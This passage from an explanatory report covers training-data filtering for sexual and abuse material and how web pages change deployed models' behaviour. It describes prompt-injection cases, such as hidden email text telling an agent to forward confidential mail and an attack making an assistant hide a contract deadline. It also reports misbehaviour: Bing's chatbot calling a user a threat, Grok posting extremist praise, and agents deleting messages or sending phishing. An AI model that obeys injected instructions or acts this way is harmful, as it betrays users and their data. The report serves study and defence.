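How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the search. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model gives little extra help when dangerous information is easy to find, because a person could search for it without one. Their test shows only that a filtered model can find an answer in a text it is given, since the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Planning an experiment from 30 papers that disagree with each other is much harder, and a model that never learned the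 field might do it badly. But a more capable model would probably need less background to understand the papers, and an agent can keep searching for whatever it finds it lacks.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends combining filtering with other defences. A company that keeps its weights private has more ways to combine them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use research only when a trusted user is logged in. Rathi and Radford also expect filtering to make hazardous material easier for a monitor to catch, because a model that lacks the background knowledge would have to work through the material at length in its written reasoning.

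## Keeping adult and illegal sexual material out of training data

Developers were removing offensive language from AI systems well before they worried about biology papers. Around 2011, IBM researchers tried to teach slang to Watson, the question-answering system that beat human champions on *Jeopardy!*, by giving it Urban Dictionary, a website that defines slang. According to *Teaching IBM’s Watson the meaning of ‘OMG’* (Lev-Ram, 2013), Watson could not tell polite language from the profanity that fills the site. It also picked up bad habits from Wikipedia, and in one test it used the word "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher. The team deleted Urban Dictionary from Watson's memory and built a filter to stop it swearing.

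Watson searched a stored collection of texts for its answers, so deleting a source was practical. With a language model, developers have to remove unwanted material before training starts.

Filters must treat adult material, which is legal sexual content meant for adults, differently from child sexual abuse material, which is illegal in most countries. A developer may decide to keep some adult material, and a page that slips through usually does little harm. Even a few copies of child sexual abuse material are too many, because the images can show real victims and a model trained on them may produce more.

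### The usual filters

The tool that needs the least computation is a word list, which catches pages that describe sex in plain terms. It misses euphemisms, deliberate misspellings and languages it doesn't cover, and it discards harmless pages that share vocabulary with pornography, such as advice on contraception.

A list of web addresses works earlier, because a crawler can skip a listed site without downloading anything from it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that developers also use such lists to avoid sites that host abuse images. The police organisation Interpol and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, maintain lists for this purpose. But new sites appear all the time, and blocking whole sites is of little use on social media, where adult posts are mixed with other content.

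Text classifiers score a whole passage, so they can often separate a sex education page from an erotic story that uses the same words. But their accuracy is limited by the labelled examples used to train them, and people disagree about what is pornographic. Image classifiers can screen pictures, including those with misleading or missing captions, but are less reliable on borderline cases such as medical photographs and paintings of nudes.

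Hash matching, by contrast, looks for particular known images. A hash is a short code computed from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so matching programs use perceptual hashes, which summarise the coarse pattern of light and dark in a picture. A resized copy gets nearly the same code as the original. The program counts how many digits differ between a new picture's code and each code in a database of known abuse images, and it reports a match if the number is small. A developer can therefore check for abuse images without holding a collection of them.

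Hash matching cannot find a new picture, because the picture has no entry in the database. It can also miss edited copies. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) used a common perceptual hash to remove duplicates from a large image dataset. It found that flipped or cropped copies could differ from the original by as many digits as an unrelated picture, so no cut-off separated copies from unrelated pictures. A neural network trained to recognise edited copies then found 5.22 million more near-duplicates. Other perceptual hashes may cope better with edits, but none can match a copy unless somebody has already found the original.

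### Current practice

Reflection, the developer of Beam, describes its filter for sexual content in only part of one paragraph of the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The paragraph does not name the filtering tools or report how much they removed from the training corpus, whose web portion began as 245 billion pages.

Aubin and colleagues give much more detail about MONET, a public set of 103.8 million captioned images. They ran three detectors for explicit images and removed the 1.19 million pictures that at least one detector flagged. If each detector independently missed 10% of explicit images, only one in a thousand would escape all three. In practice, detectors tend to fail on the same difficult pictures, so the benefit is smaller. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless images could also discard almost 3% of them between them. As a final check, the researchers inspected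 the 100 pictures most similar to a small set of explicit ones and found nothing else harmful.

The finished dataset looks less clean when other classifiers check it. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety classifiers on 1.5 million of its photographs. Individual classifiers flagged between 0.9% and 3.4% of the pictures, and 6.1% were flagged by at least one. According to MONET's own scores, none of these pictures was more likely than not to be explicit. Part of the gap arises because some of the four classifiers also flag violence, weapons and other subjects.

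### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, researchers reported finding child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators. The dataset, compiled by the nonprofit LAION, is a list of links to some 5.8 billion captioned images on the open web. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for known abuse images and published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the researchers identified more than 1,000 abuse images by hash matching. They had checked only part of the dataset, so it probably contained more. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the images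 came from many different sources. This suggests that blocking a list of bad sites would not have kept them all out.

A thousand images among 5.8 billion is about one in six million. At that rate, nearly every image flagged would be a false alarm, even with a very accurate classifier, so matching against known images is a much more practical first step.

LAION published its dataset as links, so each developer who used it downloaded a separate copy of the pictures, including any abuse images. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set certainly had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures. Before the study, LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats the possibility that the dataset contained such images. Fortune (2023) reported that LAION withdrew its datasets after the study to check them before republishing. The withdrawal could not remove the pictures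 from other people's copies or change models that had already trained on them.

LAION later released a cleaned version, Re-LAION. Aubin and colleagues checked their own collection against its "safe" edition and dropped 1.29 million images that were missing from that edition. Thiel had found far fewer abuse images, so most of the dropped images were presumably ordinary adult material or images that LAION had flagged for another reason.

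An adult-content filter is a poor substitute for tools made to find child sexual abuse images. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidelines from the child safety nonprofit and several AI companies, recommends hash matching and specialised classifiers. In a review a year later, Thorn warned that generic adult filters may miss signs specific to abuse material, such as low production quality meant to hide where a picture came from.

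Developers also have few ways to test whether their filters worked. Kale and colleagues explain that AI companies in the United States can use hashes of abuse images but generally cannot hold the images or train on them. Prompting a model to produce such images is illegal, even as a safety test. Reporting hotlines are allowed to store the images but not to test whether models can make them. Police are allowed to do both but often lack the money or expertise. So nobody can easily run the kind of experiment that O'Brien and colleagues ran for biology.

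### Why removing abuse images is not enough

An image generator can combine things that appear only separately in its training data. For example, it can produce a picture of an astronaut on a horse even if it was never trained on one. For the same reason, a model trained on both adult material and ordinary pictures of children might produce abuse images even if its training data contained none.

Thorn therefore recommends that developers of open-source models make their best efforts not to train one model on both adult sexual content and images, videos or recordings of children. It also recommends that developers not train models built to make people look younger on any adult sexual content at all. Meta (2024) cited the risk that models could combine the two kinds of material as one reason for joining Thorn's principles. Stability AI promises in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child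 Sexual Abuse* to separate them in the data for its image, video and audio models.

Researchers can test the idea only with harmless stand-ins. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on some pictures of people with blonde hair and others of people wearing glasses, with no picture showing both. The models could then generate pictures of blonde people wearing glasses, if they had been trained on enough pictures of each kind.

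Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the separation more directly in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They chose to remove the pictures of children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods caught 94% of these pictures, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions of images. They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and measured how hard it was to get a picture of a child wearing glasses, their stand-in for abuse images.

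If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Even when r is 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding. A filter that only makes success less likely is therefore a weak defence when each attempt takes seconds. In the experiment, a user of the filtered models needed at most 12 prompts to succeed with high probability. The filter had some effect, since the people in the resulting pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. But anyone who could download the weights could undo nearly all of this protection with further training, which could work even if the original filter had been perfect.

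These results give good reason to doubt that a partial filter is enough alone. They are weaker evidence about complete separation, which the detectors could not achieve. Glasses are also simple to add to a face, and other combinations might be harder for a model to produce. In an earlier experiment, researchers removed every picture of a person they could detect, and then could not get the model to draw people at all. That prevents the abuse, but few customers would want a model that can't draw people.

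### Unsafe outputs from safe training images

Friedrich and colleagues measured how the share of unsafe training images affects what a model produces. Their definition of "unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. They did not use or test for child sexual abuse material.

They started from about eight million pictures made by other image generators. A classifier called LlavaGuard judged 1.2% of them unsafe. From the eight million pictures they built seven training sets that differed in size and in the share of unsafe pictures, and trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on each. Each trained model then generated pictures for 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to provoke unsafe images. The last column of the table shows the result after further training on a small set of attractive pictures that four classifiers had all judged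 safe.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs after further training on safe images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 30.2% |
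| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 33.1% |

Raising the share of unsafe images in the training data from zero to 5% increased the share of unsafe outputs by 8.9 percentage points, but nearly doubling the training share from there added less than one point. The increase appeared only with the provocative prompts. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures counted as unsafe whatever the model had trained on, so a developer who tested only those would see no benefit from filtering.

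The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when mixed into eight million and 26.2% when mixed into one million. Since every model trained for the same number of steps, the one with the smaller set also trained on each unsafe image more often. To check whether this repetition explained the difference, the researchers trained another model, with 0.6% unsafe images, for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. For planted backdoors, by contrast, Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents mattered and their share did not. A backdoor teaches a model one unusual response to a trigger that appears nowhere else, whereas these images change the mix of pictures the model learns to produce.

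The 16.6% in the first row is the most striking result, because that model had trained on no pictures that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues checked for leftover unsafe images with all four classifiers and removed any image that at least one flagged. This discarded another 14.7% of the training set but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Training instead on real photographs from MONET, filtered with LlavaGuard, produced a higher rate, 23.1%.

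Part of the remainder comes from the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator. Developers usually take the encoder from another project, so filtering the pictures does not affect it. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, lowered the rate to 9.6%. The researchers suspect, but did not show directly, that the rest comes mostly from the model combining safe elements into unsafe pictures, much as Kale and colleagues' models combined blonde hair and glasses. The exact rates also depend on the classifier used. The first model's rate ranged from about 9% to 19% across the four classifiers, though filtering helped by all four measures.

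Filtering worked best on nudity and sexual content. Unsafe images in the original dataset added 4.1 points to the unsafe output rate. Nudity made up 28% of those images and accounted for 1.8 of the points, while weapons made up 38% and accounted for only 0.8. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with the training data. This fits the earlier distinction between facts and attitudes, because a model has to learn what a naked body looks like to draw one, but it can draw a humiliating scene using ordinary people and objects.

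The researchers found no measurable loss of image quality. On a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones (lower is better), the model trained without unsafe images scored 28.1 and the one trained on the original mix scored 27.9. The two models also scored about the same on measures of how well pictures matched their captions and how much people would like them.

The benefit of filtering shrank when the researchers trained the models further on about 3,000 safe pictures. The cleanest model's rate rose by 8.7 points to 25.3%, nearly the rate of the model trained on 5% unsafe images before the extra training. It was still the safest of the seven, but its lead over the model trained on 9.6% unsafe images fell from 9.8 points to 6.9. This is probably because the extra training made the models better at drawing, including drawing what the provocative prompts described.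 Developers routinely give image models this kind of extra training, so they should measure safety again after the last stage. These findings come from one family of fairly small models, although a version three times as large gave similar results before the extra training.

### What the filters remove by mistake

Filtering can have drawbacks that quality scores for everyday scenes do not measure. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4, the public web dataset that also appeared in the brain rot study, and reported that its word list had removed text about sexual minorities. A page about coming out or sexual health can contain a listed word without being pornographic. When such pages are removed, a model learns less about these people from ordinary writing. In its guidelines, Thorn recognises a similar danger in defining pornography and asks developers to consider context so that they do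 not worsen discrimination against marginalised groups.

General quality filters may cause the same kind of loss. To test classifiers that separate good web pages from bad ones, Reflection put together a small set of difficult cases for Beam, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public classifier, ranked a good document above a bad one only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Reflection's own classifier did so 91% of the time. The set also contained other kinds of difficult pages, so these figures do not measure only bias against taboo subjects.

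Removing pictures of children also has side effects. Creţu and colleagues found that their filtered models had trouble drawing a playground, and that prompts for "woman" or "mother" produced fewer images of young women. Kale and colleagues point out that some legitimate material, such as medical images of children, is hard to separate from what a filter is meant to remove.

Filtering Stable Diffusion 2's training data had little effect on people who already had version 1.5. The developers left out images that a classifier had scored as probably explicit. Researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit pictures, according to Creţu and colleagues, so the filter was incomplete. Even so, many users disliked the more heavily filtered versions and kept using version 1.5, which Thiel described in 2023 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

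These complaints may be compatible with the steady quality scores in "No Safe Dose". Friedrich and colleagues scored their models on captions of everyday scenes, and a model can do well on those while getting worse at a narrower subject, such as the human body. They also removed only 1.2% of the pictures, and a stricter filter could reduce quality more.

### China's 5% rule

Most developers can choose how strictly to filter legal material, but China sets a limit for public AI services. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, requires companies to check a random sample before collecting data from a source such as a website, data supplier or open dataset. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not collect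 from that source. The company must sample again after collection, and may not train on any source that exceeds 5% at that point. The rule covers 29 types of risk, extending well beyond sexual material.

The 5% limit only determines which sources a company may go on to filter. It does not allow training on data that is 5% illegal, because a separate clause requires companies to filter all training data, whatever its source, with methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks. The limit is also crude, since it excludes every page of a site where 6% are illegal but admits a huge site with 4%, which can leave a very large number of illegal pages for the filters to catch.

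The risk of wrongly approving a site depends heavily on the sample size. Suppose 7% of a site's pages were bad and a company checked 100 at random. It would find five or fewer bad pages, and so approve the site, about 29% of the time. If it checked 1,000 pages, the risk would fall below 1%.

The results from Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the second step, filtering within approved sources, matters more than the first. Their categories differ from China's, but in their experiment a model trained on 5% unsafe images produced nearly as many unsafe outputs as one trained on 9.6%. A company that only checked its sources could stay within the limit without preventing most of the harm. The standard also requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs be free of the listed risks, which gives companies a reason to go beyond the source check. But the Georgetown University centre that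 translated the standard doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

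## How reading web pages changes a deployed model's behaviour

Filtering stops at the end of training, but a finished model keeps taking in new text whenever it opens a web page. A page can change the model's answers without changing its weights, θ, because a language model works out each new word from everything in its context. It gives an answer y with probability:

p(y | instructions, request, page; θ)

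Different pages make different responses more likely. Suppose a user asks for something that a chatbot normally refuses. The chatbot may be most likely to open with an apology when its context contains only the request. Adding a long article on the subject and an instruction to answer from it makes a summary more likely.

A web page can supply facts that developers filtered out of a model's training data. It can also make the model more willing to do what its developers trained it to refuse, even if the page was not written with an AI in mind.

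### Wikipedia and the open web

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested GPT-4o mini and four open-weight models with three to seven billion parameters. Each model answered the same questions without retrieval, then as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and then as one that could search the open web. Two sets of questions invited prejudiced answers, and two contained harmful requests. Another model scored the answers for bias and safety from 1 to 5, where 5 was the best.

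The table averages the results over the five models. Both columns for agents use the same agent software.

| Measure | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, bias questions, first set | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Refusals, bias questions, second set | 75% | 53% | 52% |
| Refusals, harmful requests, first set | 97% | 80% | 78% |
| Refusals, harmful requests, second set | 84% | 63% | 61% |
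| Bias score, first set | 4.38 | 3.13 | 3.17 |
| Safety score, second set | 4.54 | 3.96 | 3.81 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that safety gets worse as access widens. On these averages, though, most of the decline appeared with access to Wikipedia alone. Opening up the rest of the web lowered refusals by another one to seven points and slightly improved the bias scores. Having a search tool seems to matter much more than which pages it can reach.

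In further tests with Llama 3.2, an agent that ran one search and read one document already behaved much less safely than the plain model. Letting it run four searches, with up to ten documents each, made only a small further difference. Better search queries helped the agent find about three times as many of the relevant documents but did not restore its safety. On 250 harmless prompts, web access made no significant difference to the scores.

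Telling the agents to consider ethical and legal problems before searching, and to check their answers afterwards, raised the web agents' refusal rate on the second set of harmful requests from 61% to 70%, still well short of the original 84%.

The paper claims that some agents behaved worse than "uncensored" copies of the same models, with weights edited to suppress refusals. On the first set of bias questions, the Llama web agent refused 46% of the time and the uncensored Llama 74%, but a model that still refuses that often is a poor example of an uncensored one. Where the edit worked well, the uncensored model behaved worse than the agent. The uncensored Qwen refused only 6% of the first set of harmful requests, while the Qwen web agent refused 55%.

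Developers still have a good reason to keep the search tool, because it raised Llama's average score on factual questions about Wikipedia articles from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5.

An agent also differs from a plain model in its prompt, which instructs it to search, fetch and answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that these instructions may lead it to treat a request as a task to complete instead of something to judge. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the page it reads.

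### Pages that argue against the request

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, came closer to separating the two by giving models the same page in different ways. They took 320 harmful requests from an existing test set and collected 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects. GPT-4 rated each page's stance from 1 (opposes the behaviour) to 5 (directly enables it). They then tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

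| How the page reached the model | Average harm |
|---|---|
| No page, only the request | 1.80 |
| Page text pasted in with the request | 2.47 |
| Model received the request, fetched the page and answered | 2.66 |
| Model fetched the page first and received the request in the next turn | 2.44 |

Most of the increase came from the page's text, which raised the score by 0.67 when pasted in without any tool. Having the model fetch the page in response to the request added another 0.19. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has acted on it by fetching a page.

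Fetching the page before receiving the request avoids that problem, and it lowered the average from 2.66 to 2.44. The extra turn might have helped by giving the model another chance to refuse, so the researchers also tried adding an unrelated, harmless turn before the usual request. This produced only about a third of the improvement. About three-quarters of the original increase remained even with the page fetched first.

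Pages that enabled the behaviour did the most harm, with an average score of 2.91, but even pages that warned against it raised the score from 1.80 to 2.25. This is a 25% increase in the average rating, not in the number of harmful answers. Because the lowest possible rating, a safe refusal, is 1, the percentage understates the change. The average distance above that minimum grew from 0.80 to 1.25. The score rose in seven of the eight models, and the increase was statistically reliable in five.

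In one case, a Qwen model refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page to read. It wrote a detailed one after reading advice for fire wardens on evacuating a building and reporting an incident, although the advice contained no such threat. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page, so those details probably came from the model's training. When the researchers masked the words specific to the subject, the model refused again, even though the page still opposed the behaviour. Pages about unrelated subjects had almost no effect, with an average harm of 1.72.

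The likely explanation is that reading a page about a dangerous subject makes the model more likely to include what it already knows about that subject in its answer. If so, filtering the training data should help, because the model would have fewer dangerous details to add to what it reads on a harmless page.

Screening the pages helps much less. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 19% of the opposing pages and only 39% of the enabling ones. When it judged the page and the request together, it caught 86% of the harmful pairs and wrongly flagged none of 488 harmless ones. But it was mostly reacting to the request, and its catch rate fell to 35% when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page. Screening the finished answers removed most of the harm but had a false-positive rate of 21–25%.

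These experiments probably exaggerate the effect on the strongest current systems. The eight models are small, and opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points. However, the scores of two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61, so not all closed commercial models were resistant. Fetching the page first also made DeepSeek-V3 more harmful, the opposite of the usual result. Yu and colleagues found that Gemma models of every size they tried, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, became less safe as agents, although the larger ones were generally safer to begin with.

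Both studies relied on automated scoring. Nawal and colleagues had people rescore 400 answers and found good agreement with GPT-4o's scores. A harder problem is that pages with different stances can also differ in length or source, which may explain part of the difference in results.

The researchers also chose every page. A system that searches for itself might refuse before it opens anything, or it might find worse pages than the ones they chose. When models with a search tool received only the harmful request, six of eleven used the tool for more than a quarter of the requests. This shows how often they started reading, but not how they would have chosen among the results.

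### Chatbots that found their own coverage

The best-known public cases involve chatbots reading about themselves or copying the people they talk to. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users soon got it to reveal its hidden instructions and its codename, Sydney, and published them. The chatbot could search the web, so it could find those posts. When Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published some of the instructions, asked what it thought of him, it looked him up and described him as a potential threat.

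About a week after the launch, Microsoft wrote that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Both causes work through the context, and a shorter chat addresses both. Microsoft soon limited each chat to five turns. It did not blame the press coverage, so the coverage's role in Bing's hostility is plausible but unproven.

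The second case has a more detailed explanation. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted praise of Hitler and antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to code separate from the language model. It wrote that for 16 hours, old instructions had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The instructions were to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, to reply like a human, and not to be afraid of offending people. According to xAI, they led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread when it should have given an unpopular but responsible reply. The company removed the code.

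This account comes from the company responsible. It attributes Grok's extremism both to other people's posts and to instructions that told Grok to imitate them. A chatbot that read the same threads under better instructions might have condemned the extremist views.

A few days later, the incident affected the answers of xAI's new model, Grok 4. xAI reported that the model had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found a viral meme about the earlier posts in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and gave that name as its answer. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or the company's owner, Elon Musk, had said on the subject. Nobody had retrained the model on any of this. A chatbot's output had gone onto the web and come back through a search within about a week, much faster than in the retraining loops described earlier.

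### Instructions hidden in a page

The Grok meme was a joke about a chatbot, but other people use prompt injection to take control of one, which the US standards agency NIST also calls agent hijacking. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email contains an instruction to the agent, in white text on a white background, to forward any message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address.

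The attack works because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the email as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the parts different authority, but nothing guarantees that it will. Browser agents are especially exposed because any page, advertisement or comment could contain an attack, and a successful attack can make use of the many actions the agent is able to take.

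The largest published test is a public competition that the security company Gray Swan organised with several leading developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

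The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how easily a single page can hijack an agent. But the success rate per attempt also depends on the attacker's skill. A few skilled participants accounted for a large share of the successes, and an expert would do better than the average entrant.

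### What the success rates measure

Anthropic has published a series of figures for its browser agent. The first two rows of the table come from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, the next two from its November 2025 update, and the fifth from *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for users. The last row comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5, as reported by The Decoder.

| Test | Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
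|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 test cases | Pilot version, no safeguards | 23.6% |
| August 2025, 123 test cases | Pilot version, new safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025, attacker with 100 attempts per setting | Opus 4.5, no safeguards | 8.0% |
| November 2025, attacker with 100 attempts per setting | Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| 2026, internal test combining known attacks | Opus 4.8, current safeguards | Under 0.08% |
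| 2026, 129 browser scenarios | Opus 5 | 0% |

The rates cannot be read as a single downward trend, because the tests changed along with the models. In the first test, for example, an email claiming to come from the employer's security team led the agent to delete the user's messages without asking. Later tests used an attacker that tried and combined many techniques. VentureBeat reported that attacks hijacked the browser agent running Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time before any safeguards engaged, a higher rate than for the much older pilot version. The most likely reason is that the attacks had improved.

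Comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons between tests. In November 2025, the same attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 13.8% of attacks with no safeguards, 10.7% with the original pilot's safeguards and 2.0% with the improved ones. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the software around it.

The number of attempts matters as much as the safeguards. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, that figure would have reached 86% after ten attempts. The slower rise suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200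 attempts failed.

Outside tests found worse results than those in the last rows of the table. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Two of Google's models resisted prompt injection best. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind.

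Open-weight models did far worse. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone who runs one of these models on their own servers has to supply the classifiers and permission checks that a company such as Anthropic builds into its product. Gray Swan works with many of the developers it tests, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the new tests, but its model had the worst result on this one.

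Attacks can do some damage without successfully hijacking the model in the usual way. *INFUSE* (2026), an academic test of a wide range of models, classified an average of 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. It also measured how well the agents did the user's task. Gemma 3 27B's score, for example, fell from 72.5% without an attack to 60.2% with one.

In August 2026 the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers and browser extensions, all of which had flaws. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes how a calendar invitation led Perplexity's Comet to take over a whole computer, a flaw Perplexity has since fixed. Anthropic's extension sent phishing emails without the user's knowledge. Gemini in Chrome resisted the attacks best, and Google was the only one of the five companies to fix everything Zenity reported.

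These demonstrations are consistent with a success rate near zero. They show that a determined expert can find an attack that works, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one. A fixed set of attacks cannot cover what that expert will try next, which is one reason the competitions are repeated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists five further rounds between January and August 2026, and a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the software that customers use.

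### Keeping page content apart from instructions

Most of the safeguards Anthropic describes are designed to recognise attacks. In training, the company puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards the model for ignoring them. One classifier scans material before it enters the context, and another checks each action before the agent carries it out. These safeguards evidently work against known attacks, but they depend on judging what an attack looks like. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers adapted to defences and easily got past them, even though the reported attack success rate had been zero.

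Another approach is to keep the page's contents separate from the instructions, so that the defence depends less on recognising attacks. Two of Microsoft's methods, Spotlighting and FIDES, do this in different ways. Spotlighting changes how untrusted text looks, for instance by putting a special character between its words, and the developer instructs the model never to obey text marked this way. The marking runs through the whole page, so an attacker cannot escape it by pretending that the page has ended. But nothing outside the model enforces the rule, so the method still depends on the model following it.

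FIDES uses ordinary software to enforce security rules. The software labels each piece of data by how far the system can trust it and how private it is, and the labels follow the data through every step. If an agent reads a stranger's web page and then tries to email the user's bank statement to someone, the labels show that an untrusted page influenced the action and that the statement is private. The software then blocks the email, however persuasive the page was.

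A stricter design divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "find the meeting date in this email and add it to the calendar". The other reads the email but has no tools and can return only a date. If the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's messages, they have no effect, because the model that reads them cannot send anything. The email can still supply a false date. The design also suits only tasks that the first model can plan in advance, which excludes requests such as following the installation guide on a website, where the user wants the agent to take instructions from the page.

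Planning first is also in tension with the results from Nawal and colleagues, whose models behaved better when they read the page before they knew the request. A fixed plan limits what an attacker can do through a malicious page, while reading the page first makes a model somewhat less likely to help a user with a harmful request. A developer worried about both risks would still need to check the request before the agent starts.

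OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to disappear, and compared it to scams, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning that month. The best models have become much harder to attack since then, but Anthropic still tells its users that the risk is above zero. It advises them to run its browser agent in a separate profile that is not logged in to their bank or health accounts, which leaves an attacker who gets past every other safeguard with much less to steal.

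## Live internet access during training and testing

Anthropic's advice about bank accounts is for people who use a finished product. Before release, the developer may have run the model with web access many thousands of times, often with fewer safeguards than customers have.

Developers give models live internet access partly because searching is a skill. A model pretrained on web pages has never had to fix a bad query or choose among search results, and it improves by trying these things and being rewarded when they work. The live web also has newer facts than the training corpus, and tests on real sites should predict a product's performance better than tests on mock-ups. Models usually act inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that carries out their actions, and they may need internet access to install software that the sandbox lacks. OpenAI used to grant access to a third-party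 service so that models could install certain packages.

The risks differ from those of ordinary use because training changes the model's weights. A customer's agent may find a shortcut without its weights changing, but in reinforcement learning, a shortcut that earns reward becomes more likely in later runs, and the released model may still use it.

A model in testing may also lack some of its protections. In its July 2026 report on failures in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic says the models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany a public release. Testers leave these off on purpose, since a classifier that blocked attacks would hide what the model can do. In some other tests, the company uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety training as well. Safeguards are also often missing when companies use models internally, according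 to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, whom Gioino cites in *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026).

### WebGPT and the dispute of 2021

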